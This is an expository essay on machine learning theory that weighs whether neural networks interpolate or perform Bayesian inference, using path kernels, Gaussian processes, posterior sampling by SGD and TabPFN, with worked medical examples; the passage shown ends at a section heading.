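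With two inputs, each unit in the first layer switches on along a line instead of at a point, so the layer cuts the input space into pieces along straight lines. With more inputs, the cuts are planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents. Further layers cut these pieces into smaller ones, but the output is still linear within each piece because, as *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) explains, feeding one piecewise-linear function into another gives a function that is also piecewise linear.

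Extra layers can multiply the number of pieces. If we double the output of f, it rises from 0 to 2 and returns to 0 as x goes from 0 to 2. A second copy that takes this output as its input will rise and fall twice, which makes four pieces. Ten copies in a row use 20 units and make 1,024 pieces between 0 and 2, while 20 units in one layer can make at most 21 on the whole line. But Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017) found in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* that a deep network can have more regions than every shallow one with the same number of units only if it has more units than inputs.

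Le Mouël and colleagues emphasise this growth, and their appendix describes a deep network as a "fractal geometry of polytopes" that can take virtually any shape without ever amounting to a model. The maximum number of regions does grow explosively, but Hanin and Rolnick, whose work the 2020 paper on local regions summarises, showed that the average number along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units.

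Delphi-2M differs slightly from this kind of network because the part that relates entries in a patient's record to one another multiplies activations, which makes the flat pieces curved. Its output still has a slope at each point, and the slope means the same thing.

### What the slope explains

Suppose x is the dose of a drug, f(x) is the predicted benefit, and the training examples covered doses from 0 to 2. Patients on doses of 0.5 and 1.5 get the same prediction, but the slopes at those doses are opposite. Raising the dose by 0.1 raises the first patient's prediction by 0.1 and lowers the second's by 0.1. The slope correctly describes how the output responds to small changes, which anyone can confirm by running the network again.

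The slope can mislead about large changes in dose. Compared with no drug, a dose of 1.5 raises the predicted benefit from 0 to 0.5, even though the slope at 1.5 is negative. A doctor who took the negative slope to mean that the dose had lowered the predicted benefit would be wrong.

The slope also describes the model rather than the drug. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, distinguishes world-directed interpretations from model-directed ones, which concern how a model arrives at its outputs and how it would respond to changes. He classes gradient saliency, which calculates such slopes for every input, as model-directed. Any reason to believe that patients do worse on doses above 1 comes from the evidence that put the peak there, and the slope contains no record of that evidence.

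At a dose of 10, the network predicts −8, a harm eight times as large as the greatest benefit it predicts at any dose. This output comes from the formula 2 − x, which the network applies to every dose above 1, even though nobody in the training data took more than 2. The doctor can therefore explain exactly why the network outputs −8, but has no reason to believe the prediction.

Flat pieces are compatible with reasons, although Le Mouël and colleagues take them as a sign that a network "learns no law". An income tax schedule has the same geometry, with one linear formula in each bracket, and a tax official can explain why a bracket starts where it does. The drug network, however, gives no statement of why its graph bends at 0 and at 1.

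### Three meanings of interpolation

Critics also say that a trained network merely interpolates between its examples. "Interpolates" has at least three meanings in this debate, and the criticism is true for only some of them.

#### Fitting the training points exactly

In statistics, a model interpolates if it reproduces every training answer exactly. The online notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* distinguishes this meaning from the older one of drawing a curve through given points.

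An exact fit to the training data is very weak evidence that a network will predict well on new inputs. In the third edition of *Deep Learning with Python* (2025), Chollet and Watson shuffle the labels of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The training loss still goes down, but performance on digits held back from training does not improve, because the shuffled labels have nothing to do with the pictures.

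*Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (Elton, 2020) goes further, arguing that no simple explanation will ever match the mechanism of a large network. The argument starts from double descent, the finding that as a network gets bigger, its error on new data falls, then rises, then falls again. Elton takes this to mean that large networks pass smoothly through their training points instead of extracting a few high-level rules. But a network that had found the right rule would also pass through every training point if the data contained no errors, so an exact fit doesn't show whether a network has extracted rules.

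Elton has better evidence that it is hard to know what a network relied on. Radiologists find the L1 vertebra by looking for the last vertebra with ribs and taking the one below it. Elton's own networks for this task were brittle, and he suspects that they relied on something like a bright object just above the kidneys. He also cites work on detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, in which visual explanations differed between equally accurate networks, even when only the networks' random starting weights differed. Some of that variation may come from the explanation methods, which Elton considers unreliable. Even so, the networks' accuracy did not show which features they were using.

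#### Predicting inside the convex hull

Interpolation and extrapolation can also be defined geometrically, using the convex hull of the training inputs. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. For pins in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A prediction counts as interpolation if the new input lies in the hull, and as extrapolation if it lies outside.

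Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that in more than about 100 dimensions, new inputs almost never lie in the convex hull of the training examples. A picture has one dimension for each pixel, so even a small MNIST digit, 28 pixels by 28, has 784. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball. As the number of dimensions d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull of N earlier ones shrinks to zero if N is below 2^(d/2)/d. Taken at face value for 100 dimensions, this means about 11 trillion examples would still be too few to give a new point much chance of lying in the hull.

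High-dimensional shapes have nearly all their volume close to the surface, an intuition that *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also gives. The outer 5 percent of a disc's radius contains about 10 percent of its area, while the outer 5 percent of a 100-dimensional ball's radius contains more than 99 percent of its volume. Almost every new point is therefore near the edge, where the training points are unlikely to surround it.

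Real pictures do not fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested MNIST and two collections of photographs, CIFAR and ImageNet. The share of test pictures inside the hull fell exponentially as the researchers used more pixels. They then repeated the test on a few randomly chosen activations from the 512 internal activations of ResNet18, a network trained on ImageNet.

| Test pictures inside the hull | 10 activations | 20 activations | 30 activations |
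|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

"Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" concludes that current models almost always extrapolate, meaning that they make predictions for points outside the convex hull of their training data. Since these predictions are often very accurate, whether a point lies in the hull is a poor guide to whether the prediction will be right.

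Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) disputes part of this in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He examined the last hidden layer, the final set of activations before the output, in several typical networks and found most test samples inside the hull there. Whether samples fall inside the hull evidently depends on the network and the activations examined. But he agrees that the hull is the wrong criterion, because measures of how close a sample lies to the training data tracked accuracy better. *Over-parameterization* (2022) found every test picture outside the hull, by a "significant yet limited" amount.

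#### Moving along a surface of plausible inputs

None of this refutes Chollet, because he and Watson distinguish their kind of interpolation from averaging inputs. If we average two handwritten digits pixel by pixel, the result is usually not a digit. But we can gradually change one digit into another so that every picture along the way still looks like handwriting. Chollet and Watson say that such pictures form a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. In their view, a network learns an approximation of this surface and uses nearby examples on it to interpret a new input.

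*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses the example of the positions of all mobile phones in three-dimensional space. The phones lie on the Earth's surface, but the straight-line average of one in London and one in Sydney is thousands of kilometres underground, so useful interpolation has to follow the curve of the Earth. If we ignore hills and aeroplanes, every new phone lies outside the convex hull of the others, because the hull is a solid with flat faces and its corners on the sphere. Even a new phone a metre from an old one is therefore an extrapolation when judged by the hull, although it is an interpolation along the surface.

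*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reconciles the two camps by arguing that most predictions lie outside the hull of the training data but are close to interpolation on the manifold, and that networks probably extrapolate poorly beyond the manifold. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of neural networks, used results discussed in the paper to argue that a network trained on even numbers succeeds on new even numbers but fails on odd ones. When the numbers are in binary, this happens because every even number ends in 0. Gradient descent changes each first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights attached to the last digit never change during training. On an odd number, the network therefore uses the random values those weights started with.

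With this meaning, the claim is hard to test because nobody can write down the surface of plausible patient records. When a network does well on a strange input, a defender of the view can always say that the input was on the surface. Bonnasse-Gahot's measures of closeness make the claim more testable, but they use distances between the network's own activations, which training has already rearranged.

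### Which meaning the criticism needs

An exact fit to the training data doesn't show that a network has no reasons for its outputs, because a network that had learned the right rule could fit exactly too. The convex hull of the training data doesn't show this either, since most inputs in high-dimensional problems seem to lie outside it. The approximation theorem doesn't involve data, and it applies just as well to a bounded domain much larger than the region the examples cover. It therefore doesn't support the claim Le Mouël and colleagues derive from it in an appendix, that "a network knows nothing outside the support of the data".

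Chollet and Watson contrast this kind of interpolation, movement along a surface, with reason, which for them includes abstraction, logic and symbolic models of the world. They tell readers not to expect more than "crude interpolation" from a deep learning model. But the contrast is less sharp than it looks. If patients' records differ mainly in how far a hidden disease has progressed, the records lie near a curve, and a patient's position on the curve is the stage of the disease. A network that finds a new patient's position has estimated an unobserved quantity from evidence, as a Bayesian network does when it estimates a patient's perfusion. The network's estimate may be poor or lack a usable measure of uncertainty, but calling the process interpolation doesn't establish either.

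The argument also covers only a single evaluation of the function. A language model evaluates its function again for each piece of text it generates and feeds the result back in, so a series of interpolations could carry out a procedure that no single interpolation does.

### A prediction as a sum over past examples

The idea that a network relies on nearby examples has a precise mathematical form. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. A kernel machine stores its training examples and predicts by adding them up:

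prediction for x = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + b

Here x₁, x₂, … are the training inputs, K is the kernel, each a is a weight that depends mainly on the example's known answer, and b is a constant. If three training examples have similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the new input and weights of 2, −1 and 3, and b is zero, the prediction is 1.8 − 0.5 + 0.3, or 1.6. Anyone can see from the sum that the first example contributed most.

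Domingos (2020) showed in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* that a trained network's prediction has nearly this form. Each step of gradient descent adjusts the weights, which changes the prediction for x. Each training example's contribution to that change is how strongly the loss was pushing the example's output up or down, multiplied by how much the same weight changes affect both that output and the prediction for x. The second factor is the dot product of the two outputs' gradients, where a gradient lists how much an output would change if each weight changed slightly. The final prediction is the sum of these contributions over all of training, plus the network's output before training, which takes the place of b. Domingos calls the accumulated gradient similarity the path kernel.

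A model with one weight illustrates this kind of similarity. Suppose its prediction is w·x, w starts at 0, and it is trained on a single example in which the input 1 has the answer 1. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises w to 0.1. This raises the prediction for an input of 1 by 0.1 and for 3 by 0.3, and lowers the prediction for −2 by 0.2. The kernel measures how much training on one input moves the prediction for another, so by this measure 3 is three times as similar to 1 as 1 is to itself. This need not match any ordinary idea of likeness. Domingos similarly notes that the peaks of a sine wave can be arbitrarily far apart as inputs and still be close by this measure.

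The same model shows that a network with a kernel form can still predict correctly far from its training examples. Training eventually brings w to 1, so a model trained only on the input 1 predicts 1,000 for an input of 1,000, which is correct if the true law is that the answer equals the input. Domingos suggests that his result helps explain why networks can fail quickly as inputs move away from the training data, but how quickly they fail depends on the kernel.

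#### The catch, and later versions

In an ordinary kernel machine, each training example has the same weight for every query. In Domingos's formula, the weights and the constant b depend on the query, as Domingos acknowledges in a remark after the theorem. Each weight is an average over training that counts moments more heavily when the example and the query were more similar. So no single list of past cases with fixed weights can explain every prediction. According to *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022), it is still under discussion whether such models are kernel machines or something more general.

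The theorem is also exact only if the learning rate is infinitesimally small. Domingos extends it to training on random subsets of the data, and thinks a similar result probably holds for other variants of gradient descent, though this has not been proved.

*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) deals with real, finite training steps. It treats each step separately, comparing the training examples' gradients, fixed at the start of the step, with the query's gradient along the whole step. Within one step, the error on each example has a single value, so the example's weight is the same for every query. The trained model is then exactly a sum of kernel machines, one for each step. This removes the approximation but makes the sum much longer. For a single step of Delphi-2M's training, storing one gradient for each of the 402,799 training participants would take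 nearly 900 billion numbers.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) uses the path kernel to predict that networks will fail when a new input has a gradient in a direction that the training examples never covered, much as odd numbers depend on weights that training on even numbers leaves unchanged. In MNIST experiments comparing handwritten training digits with printed ones, accuracy was higher where the gradients were more similar. Predictions were poor even for inputs fairly close to the training data, and worse for those further away. The pattern fits the theory, but small digit classifiers are weak evidence about much larger networks with more varied training data.

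#### What the kernel form leaves open

Domingos thinks his result casts doubt on the common view that networks discover new representations of their data, because in his account they only select from the gradients of a function that someone chose beforehand. But those gradients depend on the weights, which change during training. If a network comes to represent something useful, its gradients will reflect this, and so will the path kernel.

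The result is also too general to show that a trained network has no hypotheses. As Domingos points out, it covers every probabilistic model that learns by gradient descent, including Bayesian networks. If a program learns the probability tables of a Bayesian network for lung disease by gradient descent, its probabilities are sums over past patients. The network still has a variable for tuberculosis, and a doctor can still follow the evidence from the X-ray to the diagnosis. A sum over examples describes how training produced the model and is compatible with many accounts of how the model now works.

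### Whether resemblance is a reason

People often justify a conclusion by pointing to similar earlier cases, and courts accept such arguments. Suppose a court once held a landlord liable when a tenant fell on a broken stair, and another tenant now sues over a faulty lift. Her lawyer argues that stairs and lifts are both shared parts of a building that only the landlord can have repaired. The landlord's lawyer replies that an outside company was responsible for the lift. They disagree about whether the cases are alike in the way that matters, but each can say what that way is. A similarity score alone, such as 0.83, would not be an argument because it doesn't identify which similarity matters.

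The path kernel compares two patients across all of Delphi-2M's unlabelled weights and gives only a similarity score. The score doesn't show whether the patients are alike in their digestive diagnoses or in having hospital records. Someone who inspects the highest-scoring cases might guess what they have in common, but would need further experiments to confirm the guess.

A court may follow an earlier decision that it thinks mistaken, because treating like cases alike has value in itself. Past patients, by contrast, support a prediction only if patients the model scores as similar tend to have similar outcomes. Researchers can test this on new patients, and a good record is a reason to take the model's output seriously. But that reason is the same for every patient, so it doesn't explain why one patient's risk is higher than another's.

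Lawyers can also remove a precedent by showing that a higher court has overturned it. Suppose a hospital finds that 50 of the diagnoses in the training data were wrong. Deleting those 50 patients from the sum would not give the prediction of a network trained without them, because training would have taken a different path and changed every other term. To find the effect of the 50 patients, researchers have to retrain the network without them or estimate their influence by other means.

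Some networks make the comparison part of their design. Elton mentions one by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola that predicts from concepts or prototypes, and a "This looks like That" network by Chen and colleagues. A person can look through a short list of prototypes, but not hundreds of thousands of patients. She still has to work out in what respect the new picture looks like the old one.

Probabilistic inference also depends on resemblance. A specialist, for example, may base her prior on her own past patients. But because she has said which group she is using, a colleague can object that this patient came through the emergency department and belongs in a different group. A modeller can be equally open about a kernel by choosing it before seeing the data. People do this with Gaussian processes, where the kernel encodes a prior assumption about how closely the outputs for two inputs should vary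 together.

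## When interpolation and Bayesian inference give the same answer

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, which is the bell curve extended to several variables. A modeller specifies the process by choosing a prior mean and a kernel. The prior mean is the value she expects at each input before seeing any data, and the kernel gives the covariance between the values at any two inputs. A kernel that is high for neighbouring inputs makes smooth functions more probable, because the values at those inputs tend to vary together.

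When she observes some of the function's values, Bayes's rule turns this prior into a posterior, which is another Gaussian process. Its mean is exactly the curve that a kernel method would fit through the same points without using probability.

### One curve, two derivations

In this example, we predict a function's value at x = 1 from two noiseless observations, 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. We use a prior mean of 0 and the kernel K(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), which is 1 for identical inputs, 0.6065 for inputs 1 apart and 0.1353 for inputs 2 apart.

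A kernel method looks for a sum a₁K(x, 0) + a₂K(x, 2) that passes through both points. This requires:

a₁ + 0.1353a₂ = 0
0.1353a₁ + a₂ = 1

The solution is a₁ = −0.138 and a₂ = 1.019. The new input has a similarity of 0.6065 to both examples, so the prediction is 0.6065 × (−0.138 + 1.019), or 0.534.

The Bayesian calculation starts from the joint distribution of the values at 0, 1 and 2. For Gaussian variables, the posterior mean of the unknown value is the weighted sum of the observed values that has the smallest expected squared error. With weights w₁ and w₂, that error is:

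1 − 2 × 0.6065(w₁ + w₂) + w₁² + w₂² + 2 × 0.1353w₁w₂

It is smallest when w₁ + 0.1353w₂ and 0.1353w₁ + w₂ both equal 0.6065, which makes each weight 0.534. The observed values are 0 and 1, so the posterior mean is 0.534 × 0 + 0.534 × 1 = 0.534.

The match holds for any number of points. Let M be the table of kernel values between the observed inputs, k the list of kernel values between the new input and the observed ones, and y the list of observed values. The kernel method solves Ma = y for a and takes the dot product of a and k. The Gaussian process solves Mw = k for w and takes the dot product of w and y. Because M is symmetric, both give kᵀM⁻¹y, as long as M has an inverse.

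*Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) credits this equivalence to work by Kimeldorf and Wahba in 1970. The equivalence also holds for noisy measurements, where the posterior mean equals the result of kernel ridge regression, which balances closeness to the data against smoothness. Spline smoothing, a standard way of drawing a smooth curve through scattered points, is a special case. Spatial statisticians call the Gaussian process version kriging.

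The 0.534 therefore has two correct justifications. It lies on the smoothest curve through the two points, by the kernel's measure of smoothness, and it is the average over all functions through those points, weighted by their prior probability. The calculation both approximates a mapping and weighs hypotheses, two things that Le Mouël and colleagues contrast. Its hypotheses are functions, too many to list, and the kernel determines how probable each one is.

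### What the standard deviation adds

The posterior also has a standard deviation at each input, which measures how widely the remaining functions disagree there.

| Input | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.534 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.0003 | 1.00 |

The model predicts practically the same value at 0 and 6. The value at 0 was measured, but both observations are too far from 6 to affect the prediction there, so the model returns its prior, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Only the standard deviation shows which prediction is based on a measurement. The drug network in the previous section gave no standard deviation when it predicted a benefit of −8 for a dose far beyond its training data.

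The standard deviation also has a weakness, because it depends only on where the observations are, not on their values. If the function had been 100 at x = 2, the mean at x = 1 would be 53.4 and the standard deviation would still be 0.59, although a value of 100 is extremely improbable under this prior. Kanagawa and colleagues warn that intervals built from the standard deviation are well calibrated only if the unknown function is a draw from the chosen prior. Users therefore adjust the kernel to fit the observed values.

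The posterior standard deviation also measures worst-case error, without involving probability. A kernel defines a family of functions and gives each a norm, which is lower for smoother functions. Kanagawa and colleagues prove that the posterior standard deviation at an input is the largest error that the interpolant can make there on any function with a norm of at most 1. This bound grows in proportion to the limit on the norm. The curve through our two points already has a norm of about 1.01, so we need a limit above 1. If the true function's norm is at most 2, the prediction is off by at most 1.19 at x = 1 and at most 2 at x = 6.

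Someone who distrusts priors can thus calculate the same error bars, but has to assume a limit on how rough the function is and justify that assumption, just as they would have to justify a prior.

### Very wide networks

Before training, a neural network's weights are random, so it computes a random function. Its output adds up contributions from all the units in the last hidden layer, and a sum of many small random contributions is close to Gaussian. As the layers become infinitely wide, the random function becomes a draw from a Gaussian process, whose kernel depends on the architecture and on how the weights were drawn. If we drew such networks repeatedly and kept only those that matched the training data, the networks we kept would be draws from the posterior, and their average prediction would be a kernel interpolant.

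Nobody trains networks by discarding them. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a single network, and a different kernel describes the result. The previous section measured the similarity of two inputs by comparing the gradients of their outputs. In an infinitely wide network with suitably scaled weights, each weight moves so little during training that this similarity stays constant. It is then called the neural tangent kernel. If training uses squared error and small steps, and continues until the network fits the data exactly, the prediction is:

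f₀(x) + kᵀM⁻¹(y − y₀)

Here k and M contain values of the neural tangent kernel, f₀(x) is the untrained network's output for the new input, and y₀ lists its outputs for the training inputs.

This is also the formula for the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with that kernel and prior mean f₀, so under these conditions the trained network's prediction is a posterior mean. The prior is strange, though, because its mean is whatever function the random starting weights produced. Averaging over many random starts removes this dependence, since the average starting output is zero. But the kernel is generally not the covariance of the functions that random weights produce, so the posterior is not the one we would get by sampling random networks and discarding those that don't fit the data. The kernel and this covariance are the same if training adjusts only the last layer, and each trained network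 is then a random draw from the posterior instead of its mean.

Real networks have finite width, and training usually changes which inputs they treat as similar. The infinite-width results prove that gradient descent can carry out a Bayesian calculation, but not that Delphi-2M, the disease predictor, does so.

### Whether gradient descent samples a posterior

Researchers have also looked for a connection in networks of realistic size. Training usually relies on stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples and so adds noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) used this noise to draw approximate samples from a posterior. With a constant learning rate, the weights keep moving around an optimum, and with the right settings, their successive values approximate posterior samples. According to *A Bayesian Perspective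 on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), for training to match a known sampling method exactly, the noise would have to stay the same throughout and be equally strong in every direction, which ordinary training does nothing to ensure.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared functions instead of weights. They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different random starts and counted how often each function came up. Two copies counted as the same function if they gave every test input the same label. They then estimated how often each function would come up if they drew the weights at random and kept only networks that classified the training set perfectly. This second frequency is a posterior whose prior is how often each function comes up among untrained networks.

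The two frequencies were closely correlated across several kinds of network and datasets, including handwritten digits and film reviews. The posterior probabilities of functions that fit the training data varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and gradient descent mostly found the tiny fraction of functions with the highest probabilities. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks predict well on new data mainly because most random weights that fit the training data compute simple functions. Batch size and the training algorithm had only secondary effects.

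But they estimated the posterior with the infinite-width approximation and considered only tasks with two classes. They also cite work by Wenzel and colleagues, who approximated the posterior of finite networks and found larger differences between it and trained networks.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, tested the idea more directly. They drew random networks and kept only those that made no training errors. This takes many attempts, since a function that assigns two labels at random gets n examples right with probability 1/2ⁿ. At that rate, 30 examples would take about a billion attempts. The networks they kept did worse on new data than networks trained by gradient descent, which should not happen if gradient descent merely samples the posterior.

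The amount of data may explain part of the conflict. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) notes that experiments favouring the sampling view used larger training sets. In its own tests on three architectures and two datasets, the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) broadly supports the general picture but argues that the literal claim, that training draws a sample from the posterior, is likely false for real networks. On this evidence, gradient descent resembles posterior sampling in some settings, but nobody has shown this for the largest models.

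Even a perfect sampler would give the user less information than a posterior. Suppose 70 percent of the posterior probability belongs to functions that label a picture an 8, and 30 percent to functions that label it a 3. About 70 percent of the trained networks would then answer 8, but each network would contain only one function, so a user with one network would not learn that 3 had a 30 percent chance. Tarantola objected to this loss of information when people replaced a posterior with a single model.

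### What the training loss rewards

Most classifiers and language models train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The best output under this loss is the posterior predictive, which is the probability of the next observation averaged over hypotheses, each weighted by its posterior probability.

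The proof is short. Suppose a hypothesis h, which the model never sees, generates each training case. The model receives some evidence c and a query x, and assigns a probability q(y) to each possible answer y. Let p(y) be the share of all cases with this evidence and query in which y is the right answer. The average loss is −Σ p(y) log q(y), and the amount by which it exceeds the loss from outputting p is:

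Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

The natural logarithm of any positive number z is at least 1 − 1/z. The sum is therefore at least Σ (p(y) − q(y)), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The excess is exactly zero only if q equals p, so p is the best output. If the evidence bears on the answer only through the hypothesis, and the query by itself reveals nothing about the hypothesis, the rules of probability give:

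p(y) = Σ P(y | x, h) × P(h | c)

The sum runs over the hypotheses, and the right-hand side is the posterior predictive.

Suppose a bag holds 500 fair coins and 500 two-headed coins. Someone draws a coin and tosses it, and it lands heads. By Bayes's rule, the coin is two-headed with probability 2/3, so the next toss lands heads with probability 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. Counting gives the same answer. If somebody tosses every coin twice, about 750 land heads the first time, and about 625 of those land heads again, which is 5/6. This count doesn't require knowing that there are two kinds of coin, and a network that learned only these frequencies would achieve the lowest possible loss.

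Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) give a version of this proof in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* and point out that it doesn't show whether any particular architecture can represent or learn the best output. The proof also assumes unlimited data, and its prior is the mixture of cases in training. If the next bag has only 1 percent two-headed coins, the right answer after one head is about 51 percent, but the network will still answer 5/6. Someone using the explicit calculation would change the prior.

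### Networks trained on a chosen prior

The developers of a prior-fitted network apply the proof in reverse, by choosing the prior first and then generating training data from it. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes how a program repeatedly draws an artificial dataset from the prior, and the network learns to predict answers held back from that dataset, given the rest. As the training loss approaches its lowest possible value, the outputs approach the posterior predictive. If the datasets came from the Gaussian process in our example, an ideal network shown the points (0, 0) and (2, 1) would respond to x = 1 with a bell curve with a mean of 0.534 and a standard deviation of 0.59, without solving equations for a₁ and a₂.

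TabPFN, made by Prior Labs, is the best-known example. It predicts one column of a table from the others. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), training an earlier version used about 130 million artificial datasets. In *TabPFN-3* (2026), Prior Labs describes how it generates such datasets. A program draws a random graph of causes and effects, fills in the variables that have no causes with noise, and calculates the others from their causes with a variety of formulas. It then picks some variables as the known columns and one as the column to predict. Each graph, together with its formulas, is a hypothesis about how a table could have arisen.

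A hospital can give the trained network a table of past patients and a row for a new one, and get back a probability for each diagnosis without changing the network's weights. When the answer is a quantity, the network returns a probability for each of a fixed set of ranges, so it can represent the kind of uncertainty that the Gaussian process had at x = 6.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the newest version, released in September 2026, accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 columns, and that its strongest variant ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, a standard benchmark. The company also reports that the model ranks first overall on a broader benchmark, but that carefully tuned conventional networks still beat it on very large tables and on tables where the test cases come from a later period or a new group, such as another hospital.

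High accuracy doesn't prove that the outputs are close to the posterior predictive for the chosen prior. By default, TabPFN-3.5 averages eight predictions, each made from a reordered copy of the table. Reordering columns should not normally affect an exact posterior, so averaging presumably helps partly by cancelling approximation errors.

In its last step, TabPFN-3 compares the new row with every training row, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and averages the training labels with those weights. Prior Labs calls this step "soft nearest-neighbor retrieval". If four past patients have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the first two had the disease, the new patient gets a probability of 80 percent. TabPFN-3.5 also produces its classifications by attention over the training labels. So a network trained to approximate Bayesian inference produces its answer as a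 weighted average of training labels. Critics would call this interpolation, and it looks nothing like a calculation over causal graphs.

As with the path kernel, a doctor can see from the weights which patients counted most, but not how they resembled hers. The weights also depend on the whole table, because earlier layers let the training rows influence one another, so removing one patient could change the weights of the others. Although every training dataset came from an explicit causal hypothesis, the output doesn't list the causal graphs that would best explain the hospital's table.

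The prior is more open to criticism because it is a program that people wrote. Prior Labs found that an earlier version had trouble with rapid oscillations, and improved the program to generate them better. They also added artificial tasks in which the test data differ from the training data, to teach the network to extrapolate. But changing the prior requires retraining the network, and TabPFN-3 trained on more than 8 trillion tokens, the units of data that such networks process.

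### What identical outputs can hide

Someone who sees only an output, such as 0.534 or 5/6, cannot tell whether it came from a smooth curve, a table of frequencies or a sum over hypotheses. Showing that a network interpolates therefore does not rule out that it is performing inference. A correct posterior is also poor evidence that a network contains separate hypotheses, a prior and likelihoods.

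In the earlier clinic example, 1 percent of patients have the disease, and the likelihood ratios are 10 for the test and 4 for the symptom. Suppose, consistent with those ratios, that the test is positive for 80 percent of patients with the disease and 8 percent of those without it, and that the symptom occurs in 60 percent of patients with the disease and 15 percent of those without it. Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant show in *Bayesian models and neural networks* how to convert a probabilistic model like this one into a network with a single unit. The unit adds a constant to the weights of the findings that are present, then converts the resulting log odds into a probability. The weights are 3.83 for the test and 2.14 for the symptom, and the constant is −6.88. With both findings present, the log odds are about −0.91 and the probability is 28.8 percent, the same as before.

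The conversion loses information because the Bayesian model has five numbers (one prior and four rates) and the network has only three. The network's constant combines the prior with the evidence from absent findings, so nobody can recover the prior from the network. For example, a second Bayesian model could keep the same symptom rates but assume that 5 percent of patients have the disease, and that the test is positive for 98 percent of patients with it and 51 percent of those without it. This model would give almost exactly the same probability of disease as the first for every combination of findings.

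For a patient who has the symptom but hasn't taken the test, the first model gives a 4 percent chance of disease and the second gives 17 percent. The network has no separate output for her, because it would treat a missing test as a negative one. Anyone who knows the prior and the rates can calculate her risk, but even a perfect record of the network's outputs for fully examined patients would not be enough to do so.

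Outputs can still show that a network is not doing exact inference. Griffiths and colleagues discuss networks that learn to reproduce the results of Bayesian calculations, which avoids repeating a demanding calculation for each new case. Training favours the most common cases. In one experiment they describe, a tiny network was much better at inferences whose answers resembled those in its training than at unfamiliar ones, although Bayes's rule is the same for both. Agreement on familiar cases is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the rule. Stronger evidence would have to come from unfamiliar cases where the correct posterior is known, or from interventions on the network's activations.

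## Whether networks trained to predict learn to update beliefs

Researchers can test whether a network performs inference by giving it unfamiliar problems for which they can calculate the correct posterior. Critics expect that a memory won't help with such problems. Le Mouël and colleagues discuss long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers from each step to the next. They call this memory "not epistemic in nature" because they don't count carrying a state forward as revising a hypothesis, although Bayesian updating also works by carrying a state forward.

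### What updating a belief involves

A hidden Markov model is a process that moves between unseen states and emits a symbol at each step. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple one that repeats a cycle of three symbols: a 0, a 1, and a random symbol equally likely to be either. An observer who knows the cycle but not where it started has to work out which symbol is due. Her belief consists of three probabilities, one for each position in the cycle. Researchers also use "belief" for such probabilities inside a network, without implying that the network believes anything in the ordinary sense.

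Each position starts with a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first symbol is a 1. Either a 1 was due (probability 1/3), or the random symbol was due and came out as a 1 (probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6). The first possibility is twice as likely, so the random symbol is now due with probability 2/3 and a 0 with probability 1/3.

| Symbols so far | 0 is due | 1 is due | Random symbol is due | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
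|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The observer needs only her current belief and the newest symbol to update her belief. Like an LSTM, she carries an internal state forward and computes the next prediction from it. The question is whether the numbers inside a network correspond to the probabilities that make up her belief and change as Bayes's rule requires.

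The simulation by Le Mouël and colleagues can't show whether networks trained to predict learn to update beliefs. Once the force driving their oscillator changed, they fed the LSTM its own predictions instead of new measurements, so it had no evidence of the change. An exact Bayesian calculation cut off from the data at the same moment would also have gone wrong, unless its prior had predicted the change.

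### Problems with a known posterior

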